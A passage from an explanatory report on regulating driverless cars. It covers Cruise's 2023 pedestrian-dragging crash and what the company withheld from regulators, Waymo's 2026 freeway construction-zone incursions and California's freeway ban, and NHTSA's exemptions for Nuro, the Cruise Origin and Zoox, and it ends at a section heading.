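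| 1.78 after | It stops, for less than a tenth of a second |
| 1.83 after | It moves off again, with the woman underneath, and reaches 7.7 mph |
| 5.8 after | It registers that one wheel is turning out of step with the others and begins an immediate stop |
| 8.8 after | It comes to rest, about 20 feet further on |

The second movement happened because the software misjudged where the woman was. After a collision, it used what the laser sensors had been tracking just before the impact to work out which part of the car had been hit. The woman was lying on the ground, and the sensors detected only her raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane, so the software registered an impact to the side of the car.

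Cruise had programmed its cars to make an emergency stop after a frontal collision, but to pull over to the outermost lane, out of traffic, after a side collision of this kind. Panini was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabeled the lane's edge, so the software looked for somewhere else to stop. The pull-over was meant to bring the car to a minimal risk condition, but in this case it did much of the harm. It could have gone on longer, because the software allowed a car to travel up to 100 feet, or a full block, to find a place to stop.

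Exponent concluded that a human driver would probably have hit the woman too, given how little time there was, but that an attentive one would have noticed the impact and not driven on. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), an independent critique, argues that the car had several possible ways to avoid hitting her. Exponent's own data give that argument some support. Before the Nissan hit her, the Cruise software was predicting paths for the Nissan and the woman that were consistent with a collision, but the Cruise car did not slow down. It is hard to say whether slowing would have been enough.

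The dragging is much less open to dispute. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), a longer critique, points out that the car moved off before its remote staff had time to assess anything. One of those workers later told a Cruise interviewer that you could see and hear the bumps. A rule that the car must stay put after hitting a person until a human has looked would have prevented the dragging, though it would also have led to some blocked lanes. The car would have had to apply the rule whenever it was unsure what it had hit.

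Driving at an earlier stage probably would not have caught this. Cruise counted it as the first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles, and the chain of events was so unusual that a small test fleet might have run for decades without meeting it. But a desk review could have raised the ordinary question of when a car may move after a collision, and engineers could have tested this on a closed track with a dummy. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault. The system worked as designed but acted on bad information, which is the kind of hazard that the DMV's safety case now has to cover.

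The August vote may have contributed to the crash, but only indirectly. The car had no passenger on board, and Cruise already had permission to run driverless cars across the city at that hour. But paid service gave Cruise a reason to run more of them, and a rare failure is likely to happen sooner with more cars on the road.

### What Cruise told each agency

The first news stories blamed the Cruise car and left out the Nissan. Cruise executives knew within minutes from a short video that the stories were wrong, and spent the night trying to correct them. At 3:45 a.m. an engineering director told colleagues on an internal channel that the car had moved with the woman beneath it. More than 100 employees attended a 6 a.m. meeting where the dragging was discussed, and senior leadership discussed it at 6:45.

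Cruise then briefed five sets of officials in one day. It planned to play a 45-second video from nine cameras, which showed the dragging, and wait for questions.

| Agency | First briefing, October 3 | What Cruise told or showed it | When it received or clearly saw the full video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayor's office | 9:05 a.m. | Video with connection problems; dragging not raised | No later copy recorded |
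| NHTSA | 10:30 a.m. | Video that cut out; dragging not raised | October 3, 1:40 p.m. |
| DMV | 11:30 a.m. | Disputed which video, and how much of it; dragging not raised | October 13 |
| CPUC | About 12:30 p.m., by phone | Talking points without the dragging; disputed whether Cruise offered the video | October 19 |
| City transport, police and fire | 3:30 p.m. | Video without problems; Cruise confirmed the movement when asked | At the meeting |

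City officials immediately understood what the video showed. One asked whether the car was moving with the woman underneath it, and they had Cruise replay the video as many as half a dozen times. But the city had no power over the permits. The DMV, which did, says it learned of the dragging from another agency. The public learned of it on October 6, when *Forbes* quoted San Francisco supervisor Aaron Peskin.

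Cruise's staff expected to be asked about the car's second movement. According to notes from the preparation for the NHTSA call, a company lawyer described it as the biggest issue. Officials did not ask about it, and nobody from Cruise raised it. A Cruise employee recalled a colleague saying after the DMV meeting that they had "dodged a bullet". The press team told reporters that the car had come to a complete stop immediately after the impact, and kept saying so for hours after the company's leaders knew it was untrue.

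Cruise's written reports were also incomplete at first. NHTSA requires a company to describe what happened before, during and after a crash, but Cruise's first report, drafted by a paralegal, left out the dragging, as did the ten-day update. Cruise added it in the third report, on November 3, after General Motors pressed for it.

The DMV had to rely on a video call. It did not even have a written account of that kind to check, because Cruise held that the state's collision report for autonomous vehicles was required only for cars on testing permits, and Panini was running on a deployment permit. On that reading, a company had to give the DMV less information about a crash once it was approved for public service, when far more people encountered its cars.

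Quinn Emanuel found poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but no proof that anyone had set out to mislead them. The firm, whose clients were Cruise and General Motors, interviewed 88 current and former Cruise employees and contractors but no regulators. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, points out that the firm's report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but doesn't cover those at General Motors. Luu, who published a condensed version of the report, considers Cruise's conduct normal for a technology company and probably more open than most. That may well be true, and if so, a regulator has reason not to rely on the company's own account.

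### Suspension, recall and closure

On October 10 the DMV asked for complete footage from nine cameras. Three days later Cruise showed it a longer video made from six camera views. The video left out the low front angles that showed the impact and the pull-over most clearly. Officials asked where the nine-camera version was, and Cruise uploaded it the same day. At a meeting on October 16, one DMV official said Cruise had misled them.

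The department suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits on October 24, effective immediately. The four grounds it cited in *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) amount to two complaints, that the cars were not safe for the public and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise could still test with a safety driver. To get its permits back, it had to explain what caused the crash and why it had not shared the complete data at the start, and show that it had tested a fix. The commission's permission for paid driverless rides lapsed at the same time.

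Cruise's driverless cars stayed on the road for the 22 days between the crash and the suspension. On October 3 its engineers asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix, but Vogt and the chief operating officer decided that one very unusual crash did not justify it. If the briefing had been complete, the regulator would have known about the dragging that morning and might have grounded the fleet.

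NHTSA had opened its own investigation on October 16, covering four incidents in which Cruise cars might not have taken enough care around pedestrians. Cruise had reported two of them, and the other two were known only from social media. In late October the company stopped driverless operations in every city, and on November 2 it filed a recall of 950 driving systems, with a software update that would have kept Panini stationary. Vogt resigned, the company dismissed nine executives, and in December it laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

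In January 2024 Cruise offered the commission $75,000 to settle the charge that it had withheld information, and in June the commission approved a settlement of $112,500. In September NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty for the incomplete crash reports. In November Cruise agreed to pay a $500,000 fine and admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, which was considerably worse conduct than Quinn Emanuel had found.

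All of this came to about $2.1 million, a small sum beside the billions General Motors had put into Cruise. Losing the permits hurt Cruise far more. It never resumed driverless service in San Francisco, and in December 2024 General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand.

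## Waymo on California freeways, 2024 to 2026

Waymo won approval for paid driverless service in San Francisco on the same day as Cruise, and it kept its permits. It next expanded onto freeways, which the DMV had permitted years before Waymo carried the public on them. Waymo itself chose the steps in between. In spring 2026, about five months after public freeway rides began, Waymo recorded 13 incidents in which its cars drove into freeway construction zones. The company changed its procedures, then its software, but its cars drove into freeway construction zones again in November. The DMV then barred driverless Waymo cars from freeways but let them stay on ordinary streets.

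### A permission that already covered freeways

In March 2024, commission staff approved paid Waymo service on more of the San Francisco Peninsula and in parts of Los Angeles. Axios' *Waymo receives approval to operate on San Francisco freeways* (2024) described this as permission to sell freeway rides. At the time, Waymo had tested its robotaxis on San Francisco freeways only with a safety driver.

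But the permission to use freeways was older. Waymo had applied in December 2022 to operate on "freeways, highways, city streets, rural roads" with speed limits up to 65 miles an hour, according to *Protest of Waymo LLC Tier 3 Advice Letter (0001)* (2023), an objection from San Francisco's transportation agency, SFMTA. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Resolution TL-19144* (2023), which granted the application, cites the same top speed as part of the operating domain the DMV had approved. The DMV's amendment of January 11, 2024 also lists freeways, according to an attachment to Waymo's *Advice Letter 0002* (2024), but its main effect was to enlarge the area where Waymo could operate. This made the existing freeway permission far more valuable, because freeways are of limited use to a robotaxi that can't go far beyond San Francisco but are the obvious way to cross a territory that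 extends down the Peninsula and into Los Angeles.

It is hard to tell what evidence the freeway permission was based on. Under the rules at the time, the DMV had to be satisfied that the cars were "safe to operate on public roads", according to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0002* (2024). In its January 2024 letter to the commission, Waymo cited tens of millions of autonomous miles on public roads, tens of billions in simulation, and a crash comparison covering 7.1 million driverless miles, but gave no separate figures for freeways. The DMV may have had more evidence in the permit application. San Francisco had already complained that Waymo wanted basic operating data kept confidential.

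The city had also warned that blanket approval would leave all expansion within San Francisco to "the company's sole discretion". Commission staff set this warning aside, as they did the county transportation authority's request when it asked again for step-by-step approval in February 2024. Waymo did end up deciding on expansion itself, at least for freeways.

Waymo used its discretion cautiously. Its permit allowed it to carry employees or the public on freeways, but it started with employees. It waited until November 2025, about 20 months after the commission's approval, to offer freeway rides to the public. It began with select riders and planned to add more over time, according to KQED's *Waymo Expands Service to Bay Area Freeways and San José Airport*. Police1 reported that those riders could travel 45 miles down US 101, from near San Francisco City Hall to San José's airport.

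A regulator might well have chosen the same order. But Waymo did not have to pass a review between stages, since its freeway permission did not depend on what it learned from its employees' rides. A review before the public launch would have given the DMV a chance to ask how the cars handled closed lanes.

### Thirteen incursions in the spring of 2026

The spring incidents appear in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with NHTSA. The table also includes the two incidents that followed in November.

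| Date in 2026 | Place | What the cars did | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apr 11 and 19 | Phoenix | Drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones, in six events | Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved its handling of closures |
| May 18 | San Francisco Bay Area | Seven cars drove between cones into lanes under construction | Waymo restricted freeway driving again, then recalled the software |
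| Nov 5 | US 101 near Burlingame | Three cars entered an active construction closure | Part of the DMV's case for its order |
| Nov 6 | I-280 in San Francisco | One car tried to pass police who were holding back traffic | DMV barred driverless freeway operation on Nov 11 |

Waymo's internal Field Safety Committee began reviewing the Phoenix events on April 20, the day after the last of them. These construction zones were planned in advance, which makes them the easiest kind to avoid. If the highway agency publishes a closure, a company can mark it on its map and route its cars around it. Waymo's response in April consisted of operational measures, including better awareness of freeway closures. Such measures do little when a car reaches a closed lane that Waymo doesn't know about.

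Four weeks later, the seven Bay Area cars drove through the cones. The committee met the next day and restricted freeway driving until Waymo had found and dealt with the root causes.

In the recall report, Waymo said the software failed to recognize the construction zone "and/or" entered it because it gave too much priority to avoiding a different hazard on the freeway. Because of the "and/or", it is unclear how many of the seven cars made each mistake.

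In a recognition failure, the car detects cones or signs but doesn't identify the lane as closed, so engineers need to improve what it detects or how it interprets them. A ranking failure can happen even when the car has recognized the zone. Suppose a truck drifts toward a robotaxi traveling at 60 miles an hour beside a row of cones. The robotaxi can avoid the truck by driving between the cones, but there may be road workers on the other side. If engineers make the software treat the cones as a solid wall, the robotaxi may brake hard in fast traffic. Any change to the ranking makes some other risk worse, and Waymo has to check the new ranking against many combinations of hazards.

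Stopping in a freeway lane is dangerous, so engineers have good reason to keep the car moving. That may be why the ranking went wrong, though Waymo did not explain it in the report.

Waymo says its cars navigate more than 10,000 construction zones every day, according to Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*, but that figure isn't limited to freeways, so it can't be used with the thirteen incidents to calculate a freeway failure rate. The incidents also came in clusters, with five on one day in Phoenix and seven on one day in the Bay Area. Robotaxis share their software, so if one misreads a closure, the cars behind it are likely to do the same until somebody intervenes, whereas the driver behind a human who misreads it may well read it correctly. In a larger fleet, more cars make the same mistake before anyone can react.

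Waymo could probably have found at least the recognition problem earlier. Cones and closure signs are cheap, and engineers can lay them out on a closed track in as many patterns as they like. Waymo had also driven autonomously on freeways for years before it took passengers there, according to *What California regulators want from Waymo* (Nusca, 2026). The problem may have survived those years partly because a good safety driver steers away from a closure before the software can make a mistake.

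### The recall and the two dates for the return

Waymo's Safety Board reviewed the problem on June 1, asked for more information, and decided on a recall on June 8. That was three weeks after the incident, which would have been slow if Waymo had not already restricted freeway driving on May 19.

The recall covered all 3,871 fifth-generation driving systems that could drive on freeways without a human driver. Waymo reported that 100 percent of them had the defect, as one would expect of a software fault. *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* (Curry, 2026) reported the 13 incidents on June 22. The version of the recall report dated July 2 describes events of late June, so it is evidently an update.

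Waymo began installing new software on June 16, and every driverless car had it by June 29. The update was meant to recognize freeway construction zones better, rank them above other freeway hazards where appropriate, and slow the car whenever it detected that it might be in one. It also improved the response to emergency vehicles there. Waymo also changed its procedures to catch planned closures and to let remote assistance staff do more if a car entered a zone anyway. These changes were much broader than the April repair and addressed both stated causes.

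Waymo told NHTSA that it began to resume freeway operations on June 25. Public freeway rides returned on July 29, first in Phoenix, with Miami, Los Angeles and the Bay Area to follow "soon", according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*. The dates probably differ because "freeway operations" includes driving without public passengers. If so, Waymo ran the new software on freeways for almost five weeks before it sold rides there again, much as it had put employees in the cars before the public launch.

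Waymo sensibly took no public riders on freeways for five weeks, but it then gave up the further precaution of keeping them away from roadworks. In a statement reproduced by Gizmodo, it said it would resume freeway driving "across its entire service area, including areas with construction". It could have kept public rides off stretches with roadworks for a few more months and tested the repair there with safety drivers. Riders would have lost some routes, but a trained person would have been on hand to correct any failure.

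The federal recall process didn't require an outside test either. The company chooses the remedy and does not have to prove to NHTSA that it works before putting the cars back on the road. On August 14, sixteen days after public freeway rides resumed, the California Public Utilities Commission approved Waymo's paid service in its larger territory without reviewing how the cars drive.

### The November incidents and the DMV's order

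On November 5, a little over four months after Waymo's cars returned to freeways, three of them drove into a construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, a Waymo on I-280 tried to pass police cars that were running a traffic break, in which they deliberately slow or hold back all the traffic behind them. A widely shared video shows an officer swerving in front of the robotaxi to slow it down (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

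The I-280 incident suggests a gap in the June repair. In the recall report, Waymo described an improved response to emergency vehicles when the car detects that it may be in a construction zone. But police can run a traffic break on an open stretch of freeway, where that improvement might never take effect.

On November 11 the DMV restricted both Waymo's deployment permit and its driverless testing permit, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). The restrictions bar Waymo from running driverless cars on any California freeway, with or without passengers. The DMV called Waymo's freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety". DMV spokesperson Jonathan Groveman cited "recurring incursions" into active construction zones despite "a prior restriction and corrective actions" after the May 18 incidents (quoted in Popa, *California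 bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*, 2026).

Groveman's statement doesn't make clear who imposed the earlier restriction, and the recall report mentions only Waymo's own. If he meant that one, the DMV let the company decide when its cars were ready to return. If the DMV had also imposed one, it let the cars return on evidence that turned out to be too weak. Either way, on April 28, less than three weeks before seven cars drove among the cones in California, the DMV had adopted rules expressly allowing this kind of restriction. It could have demanded proof of the repair in June, when Waymo's freeway service was already suspended and waiting would have caused little further disruption.

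The DMV issued its order six days after the US 101 incident, compared with 22 days between the Cruise crash and Cruise's suspension. The cases are not fully comparable, because the DMV already knew about Waymo's construction-zone problem and did not have to seek missing video. But it also had a remedy that fitted the problem. The order in effect returned Waymo to the testing phase on freeways, with trained specialists at the wheel, and left it at full deployment on other streets, where Waymo says it provides more than half a million trips a week.

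The order took effect on November 11, but the public did not learn of it until November 17, when the *San Francisco Business Times* reported it. Waymo also paused driverless freeway rides outside California, where the DMV has no authority. It had offered them in the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Other states and cities had an interest in knowing right away that California considered the same software an imminent hazard.

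### What Waymo has to show

To get the restriction lifted, Waymo must give the DMV evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road conditions. The DMV has not announced a mileage target, a pass mark or a timetable.

Waymo replied that the US 101 incident involved no injuries or collisions and that the episodes were largely isolated. It said it was reviewing how its cars perform on freeways and working with the DMV and other state officials to resume driving there. The company says its overall crash record is much better than that of human drivers. That record matters, but an average over all roads can hide a serious weakness on one type of road, and crews repairing a freeway at night depend on drivers staying out of the lanes they have coned off.

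By early December 2026 there was no report that the DMV had lifted the restriction. The Waymo app warned riders going to San Francisco's airport that the trip would take longer because the route avoided the freeway, according to Focal News' *California DMV Bars Waymo Robotaxis From All Freeways, Citing Safety Hazards* (2026).

Waymo's cars failed again after each repair, which suggests that replaying the known incidents with the new software is not enough. If the software passes, the DMV will learn only that Waymo has fixed those incidents. In a better test, outside experts working for the DMV would arrange closures and police maneuvers that Waymo's engineers had not seen while writing the fix.

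### School buses and flooded roads

Waymo had already had a similar problem with school buses. American drivers must generally stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off. In September 2025, a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo driving around one, and NHTSA opened an investigation the following month. In Austin, the school district counted and reported more violations caught by cameras on its buses. Waymo updated its software in November and filed a recall in December, but the district recorded further violations after the update.

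Here too the first repair failed, which the district discovered from its own camera recordings. The district had a strong reason to check them and did not need Waymo's permission to publish what it found. Highway agencies could do much the same for construction zones, because many already have crews and cameras at the site. They would need a simple way to send the DMV a report whenever a driverless car drove through the cones.

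In May 2026, the month of the Bay Area incursions, Waymo also issued a recall over cars driving onto flooded roads. Floods are harder for outsiders to monitor, since water can cover a road with no cameras or workers nearby. A regulator would usually have to rely on the company's own data or on a passer-by with a phone. But engineers can work out before a storm what a car should do when its sensors can't detect the road surface, and they can test it on a deliberately flooded track.

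## Federal exemptions: Nuro, Cruise Origin and Zoox

Waymo needed no federal permission to run driverless cars on freeways, because its robotaxis are ordinary cars with steering wheels, pedals and mirrors. A company that leaves those parts out must first get an exemption from NHTSA. In July 2026 Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, became the first to receive one for a commercial passenger service. The legal test dealt mostly with equipment such as wipers and brake pedals, but NHTSA added conditions that amount to the first federal stages for deploying driverless cars.

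### Why a missing brake pedal matters

A manufacturer may not sell a vehicle, or otherwise put it into interstate commerce, unless it complies with every applicable federal safety standard. Many of those standards assume a human driver. The brake standard, for example, requires a pedal, which the Zoox robotaxi lacks because nobody is meant to drive it, as NHTSA's *Zoox-Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption* explains. The car therefore fails the standard however well it brakes.

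Most robotaxis and driverless heavy trucks on American roads need no exemption because they are converted ordinary vehicles, according to Sidley's *NHTSA Announces a Host of Actions on Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). They keep their pedals and so still comply with federal safety standards.

So the federal requirement applies to vehicles with unusual designs, which are not necessarily the risky ones. A company with years of testing may have to wait a long time for permission to leave out a mirror, while a beginner with poor software needs no permission from NHTSA if it uses a conventional car. A state may well stop the beginner, however.

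### Two kinds of exemption

The commercial route is called Part 555, after the part of the federal regulations that governs it. NHTSA must publish the application, invite comments and publish a reasoned decision. It has to find that the exemption serves the public interest and meets one of four legal grounds. One is economic hardship, for makers of fewer than 10,000 vehicles a year, and two others cover new safety features and low-emission vehicles. Zoox used the fourth, which requires a company to show that the standards would keep it from selling a vehicle at least as safe overall as compliant ones. The word "overall" helps applicants because it lets them offset a missing feature with a better one elsewhere.

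An exemption on this ground covers up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years. The two years limit only when the company may build the cars, according to NHTSA's *Interim Part 555 Guidance and Enhanced Application Instructions*. A car built on the last day can stay in service for as long as it lasts, under the terms of the exemption. If the company applies for renewal at least 60 days before the exemption expires, it can also keep building until NHTSA decides. The cap therefore limits how fast public exposure to these cars can grow, but not how large it can eventually become.

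The second route is a special exemption for research, demonstrations, training, racing and a few other purposes. NHTSA grants it by letter, usually after several rounds of questions. From 2016 through 2025 the agency exempted more than 460 imported automated vehicles under it for over 360 projects, according to NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026). That averages little more than one vehicle per project, so most of these trials must have been very small.

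Until April 2025, NHTSA gave these demonstration exemptions only to imported vehicles, because its regulations covered only imports. It then extended them to American-built vehicles, and Zoox received the first of the new exemptions that August.

### Nuro and the Cruise Origin

The waiting times for three commercial petitions differ a lot, and not in the order one might expect.

| Vehicle | Application | Outcome | Time |
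|---|---|---|---|
| Nuro delivery vehicle | Oct 2018 | Granted Feb 2020 | About 16 months |
| Cruise Origin | Feb 2022 | Withdrawn in 2024 without a decision | Over two years |
| Zoox robotaxi | Aug 22, 2025 | Granted July 30, 2026 | 342 days |

Nuro, a California company, built a small delivery vehicle that carried groceries and no people, at no more than 25 miles an hour. Low-speed vehicles have to meet far fewer federal requirements than cars, and Nuro mainly wanted to leave out the mirrors and the usual windshield. With no occupants to protect, this was about the easiest case NHTSA could have had, but the agency still took sixteen months to decide it.

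The Origin was a harder case. Cruise and General Motors designed it as a passenger shuttle without a steering wheel or pedals. NHTSA published their petition on July 21, 2022, together with one from Ford. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2022), which represents most of the car industry, urged the agency to grant both quickly. Cruise never received the exemption, and General Motors withdrew the petition in the same year it stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis.

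In a letter to manufacturers, NHTSA (2025) acknowledged that its reviews had taken longer because it applied fixed conditions to a changing technology. The agency had been trying to write one set of terms for a vehicle's whole life. For a driverless car, that means deciding at the outset what it may do in cities and at speeds its software can't yet handle.

While the Origin waited, Cruise ran its software on public streets in converted Chevrolet Bolts, which had steering wheels. In October 2023, a Bolt with nobody at the wheel dragged a pedestrian. The federal process had delayed the Origin but did not affect the Bolts. The delay may still have done some good, since 2,500 Origins a year would have been a much larger fleet than the 950 driving systems Cruise recalled. But the delay was not based on anything NHTSA had learned about the software.

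### Zoox certifies its own car

In 2022 Zoox declared that its robotaxi met all applicable federal standards, although the vehicle had no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. Under self-certification, it didn't need anyone's approval to do so. Zoox later told NHTSA that it had designed the car from the beginning to comply with every "applicable" standard. That word is open to interpretation, since it could be argued that a rule about the driver's foot doesn't apply to a car with no driver.

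NHTSA ordered Zoox to explain its reasoning and received an answer on November 7, 2022. It opened an investigation on March 3, 2023, and inspected two of the cars. In December 2024, 21 months into the investigation, it sent Zoox a report listing multiple apparent violations, according to NHTSA's closing summary. The car plainly had no mirrors, so the dispute was about whether the law required them, and nearly two years is a long time to settle that question. In the meantime, California had Zoox's own statement that the car complied.

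The demonstration exemption of August 2025 ended the dispute. NHTSA's terms allowed Zoox to carry members of the public at up to the posted speed limit while remote assistants monitored the service, but not to run a commercial service, so it offered free rides. By July 2026 it had a demonstration fleet of 105 vehicles, according to Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too*. In earlier years, demonstration exemptions had been used for one-vehicle projects.

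In its request, Zoox argued that it would own and run every car itself, so it could fix any problem quickly across the fleet. This is a good argument, because if NHTSA finds a fault in cars that people have bought, it has to reach thousands of owners, while a robotaxi company can ground its fleet the same day. But the company has to be willing to do that, or the regulator has to be able to force it to.

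California's rules for hired vehicles also assume parts that a driverless car may not have. The state requires a 19-point inspection that includes the wipers, mirrors, speedometer, muffler and exhaust. Zoox (2025) asked the CPUC to excuse it from inspecting equipment its car doesn't have.

### The commercial exemption of July 2026

Zoox filed its commercial petition on August 22, 2025, less than three weeks after NHTSA's demonstration letter. NHTSA asked for more information about the vehicle, its driving system and its operations, then opened a 30-day comment period in March 2026 and received 120 comments. NHTSA (2026) waived parts of eight standards from July 31, 2026 to July 31, 2028. The last column shows where each standard stood in NHTSA's plans to rewrite the rules for cars without drivers, mostly as set out in *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated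 Vehicle Innovation*.

| Standard | Subject | Revision, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 103 | Windshield defrosting and defogging | Proposed |
| 104 | Windshield wiping and washing | Proposed |
| 108 | Lamps and reflectors | Planned |
| 111 | Rear visibility | Planned |
| 135 | Brakes | Proposed |
| 201 | Protection of occupants who hit the interior | Planned, for sun visors and warning labels |
| 205 | Window glass | Under way, according to Sidley |
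| 208 | Protection of occupants in a crash | Planned, for sun visors and warning labels |

None of the eight standards is for steering, although the missing steering wheel drew a lot of publicity. Several concern the driver's view, which a car that uses cameras and lasers doesn't depend on in the same way. The car still needs clean sensors in the rain, and a standard for windshield wipers can't ensure that.

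NHTSA also had to change its own regulations. Part 555 had covered only vehicles built after an exemption took effect, which would have excluded the 105 cars Zoox already had. On July 31 NHTSA published an interim final rule removing that limit. Such rules take effect before the agency has considered comments. A company can now also start production before it has an exemption. That makes sense for a fleet whose cars already have a record on the road, but future applicants may have built many vehicles by the time they apply, and NHTSA may find it harder to refuse them.

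The federal exemption cleared the way for paid rides in Las Vegas, but Zoox still needed state permits to charge for rides in California, according to Tolomia (2026), *Amazon's Zoox wins federal clearance to deploy paid robotaxis without steering wheels*.

### How the operational authorizations work

NHTSA dealt with the problem of fixed conditions by splitting the permission in two. The exemption waives the eight standards and permanently requires Zoox to accept continuing oversight. A separate document, the operational authorization, sets out what the cars may currently do. NHTSA issues the first authorization with the exemption so that Zoox can begin at once. NHTSA can then replace the authorization without reopening the whole case.

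A company can ask for a new authorization to enter another city, change a condition or add a capability. NHTSA can also tighten the terms if a safety problem appears. Its guidance sets no minimum mileage for an expansion, unlike California's April 2026 rules. The agency negotiates the initial conditions with the applicant and publishes each authorization in the docket. The public can comment on the exemption, but the guidance provides no comment period for later authorizations, so a city could find out from the docket that NHTSA had added it to the service area.

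*NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation*, a summary by the law firm Baker Donelson, gives the most detailed account of the first conditions. Zoox must have trained remote assistants available at all times. Its cars may not drive in adverse weather or carry children under eight without an older companion. NHTSA also requires the remote operators to work in the United States, according to Carrier Management (2026).

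Zoox must report events such as disengagements, lane departures and tickets for moving violations every month. It must disclose major software and hardware releases before they go into use. After an incident, it must send crash data, video and police reports within set deadlines. NHTSA also asks Zoox to report inappropriate stops on the road, which San Francisco's fire department spent much of 2023 trying to get counted.

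The requirement to send video addresses one of the worst problems in the Cruise case, where regulators depended on what the company chose to show them in a meeting. A company can still withhold or edit a recording, but doing so now breaches a condition of its permission.

It is slightly odd that NHTSA asked for disengagements three months after California dropped its own disengagement reports as meaningless. The number may be more informative for a car with no controls, because no cautious safety driver can take over early, so a disengagement is more likely to mean that the system could not continue. But NHTSA will need to define disengagement precisely, or Zoox's monthly figure will be as hard to interpret as the old Californian ones.

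NHTSA can modify, suspend or revoke the authorization at its discretion. The conditions also include what Baker Donelson calls a "kill switch", which lets the agency order every Zoox car to stop operating if it identifies an imminent safety risk. If the cars stopped in their lanes, they could block a city's streets. But to end the exemption itself, NHTSA must find that it no longer serves the public interest and the purposes of the safety law, or that the company obtained it with false or misleading information. Anyone may petition NHTSA to end the exemption.

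NHTSA can therefore restrict part of Zoox's service and leave the rest running, much as California's DMV can under its 2026 rules. For an ordinary robotaxi, NHTSA would normally have to open a defect investigation and press for a recall.

### Whether NHTSA examined the driving

NHTSA acknowledged in the grant notice that there is no federal performance requirement for the system that replaces the human driver. It added that, when deciding on an exemption, it "has no authority to require a higher level of safety performance" (quoted by Axios).

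That follows from the legal test, under which NHTSA compares the exempt vehicle with one that complies with the standards. A compliant vehicle may carry any driving software. The agency can therefore check whether a Zoox stops in as short a distance as a car with a brake pedal, but it has no federal standard for judging whether the Zoox brakes when it should. If NHTSA required better driving from Zoox than the law requires from a conventional car converted to drive itself, it would be penalizing the company for its vehicle's physical design.

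Critics therefore have a strong case that regulators examined wipers and mirrors more closely than driving. Cathy Chase, who leads a road-safety group, told Axios that there was no evidence yet that autonomous vehicles were safe. That is too broad a claim about the whole industry, since Waymo has published crash comparisons covering millions of miles, but she is right that this exemption required no proof of safe driving.

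NHTSA did look at the driving system, however. It questioned Zoox about the system, and in its guidance it invites applicants to submit a safety case, their testing history, their sensors' limits and their emergency plans. Most of this is optional, but an applicant that leaves it out can expect more questions. The agency must also find that an exemption is in the public interest, and it may set whatever terms it considers appropriate. Jonathan Morrison, NHTSA's administrator, said the car's equipment exceeded the equivalent requirements but that the agency still wanted to ensure the automated system would "operate appropriately", according to Carrier Management.

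The exemption was therefore a weak check on driving, since Zoox did not have to pass a driving test. Oversight after the exemption is fairly strong, because NHTSA will see a good deal of how the cars drive and can react quickly. NHTSA can find problems early if the first authorizations keep the fleet small and its staff read the monthly reports. If it lets Zoox build all 5,000 cars before working out what the reports mean, the conditions will have delayed scrutiny, and Zoox will have more cars than the 3,871 that Waymo recalled in June 2026.

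A more serious weakness is that these conditions apply only to vehicles that need an exemption. NHTSA can limit the weather in which 105 Zoox cars drive, because they lack pedals and wipers, but it can't set such limits for Waymo's thousands of converted cars. In January 2025, NHTSA had proposed a broader, voluntary national program called AV STEP (NHTSA, 2025). Companies with any kind of automated vehicle could have joined after an independent assessment of their safety processes, and NHTSA would have set terms for their operations. The Zoox conditions have the advantage of being mandatory, but they cover only a small part of the industry.

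### The Standing General Order

For all the other fleets, NHTSA relies heavily on the Standing General Order, its 2021 order on crash reporting. Before that, the agency learned about crashes from news stories, police, local officials or companies that volunteered the information. Manufacturers and operators must now report specified crashes involving driverless cars or cars with certain Level 2 driver assistance by a deadline. NHTSA uses the reports to ask follow-up questions, look for patterns and decide when to investigate. It can also penalize companies that violate the order, as it did when Cruise filed incomplete crash reports.

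In April 2025 NHTSA amended its crash-reporting order, effective June 16, to drop types of crash that had seldom led to follow-up or in which automation was unlikely to have played much part. NHTSA says companies must still report most of the crashes that earlier versions covered. Dropping trivial reports is reasonable if staff were spending time on parked cars that someone had bumped into. But some early warnings also look trivial, and if companies no longer report them, nobody can look for patterns among them.

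Crash reports miss a lot in any case, such as a robotaxi blocking an ambulance or driving between cones past a road crew without hitting anything. The order also doesn't require companies to report total miles, so a rise in crashes may just mean the fleet has grown.

NHTSA evidently learned of the trouble with emergency crews anyway. On July 8, 2026, it wrote to driverless car developers about "a clear pattern" of interference with police and other first responders. According to *Green Lights and Red Flags* (Fischer, 2026), the agency had documented cars that drove into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flares, smoke and flashing lights. It called developers to meetings by the end of the month and threatened enforcement, but named no company and set no standard. San Francisco officials had been describing the same problem since 2022.

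Zoox had recently recalled its software because of how its cars dealt with heavy smoke, as Transport Topics' *Amazon’s Zoox gets green light to deploy 5,000 robotaxis* noted in its report on the exemption. For Zoox, at least, NHTSA could now put a requirement about emergency scenes into the next authorization.

### New standards and pending bills

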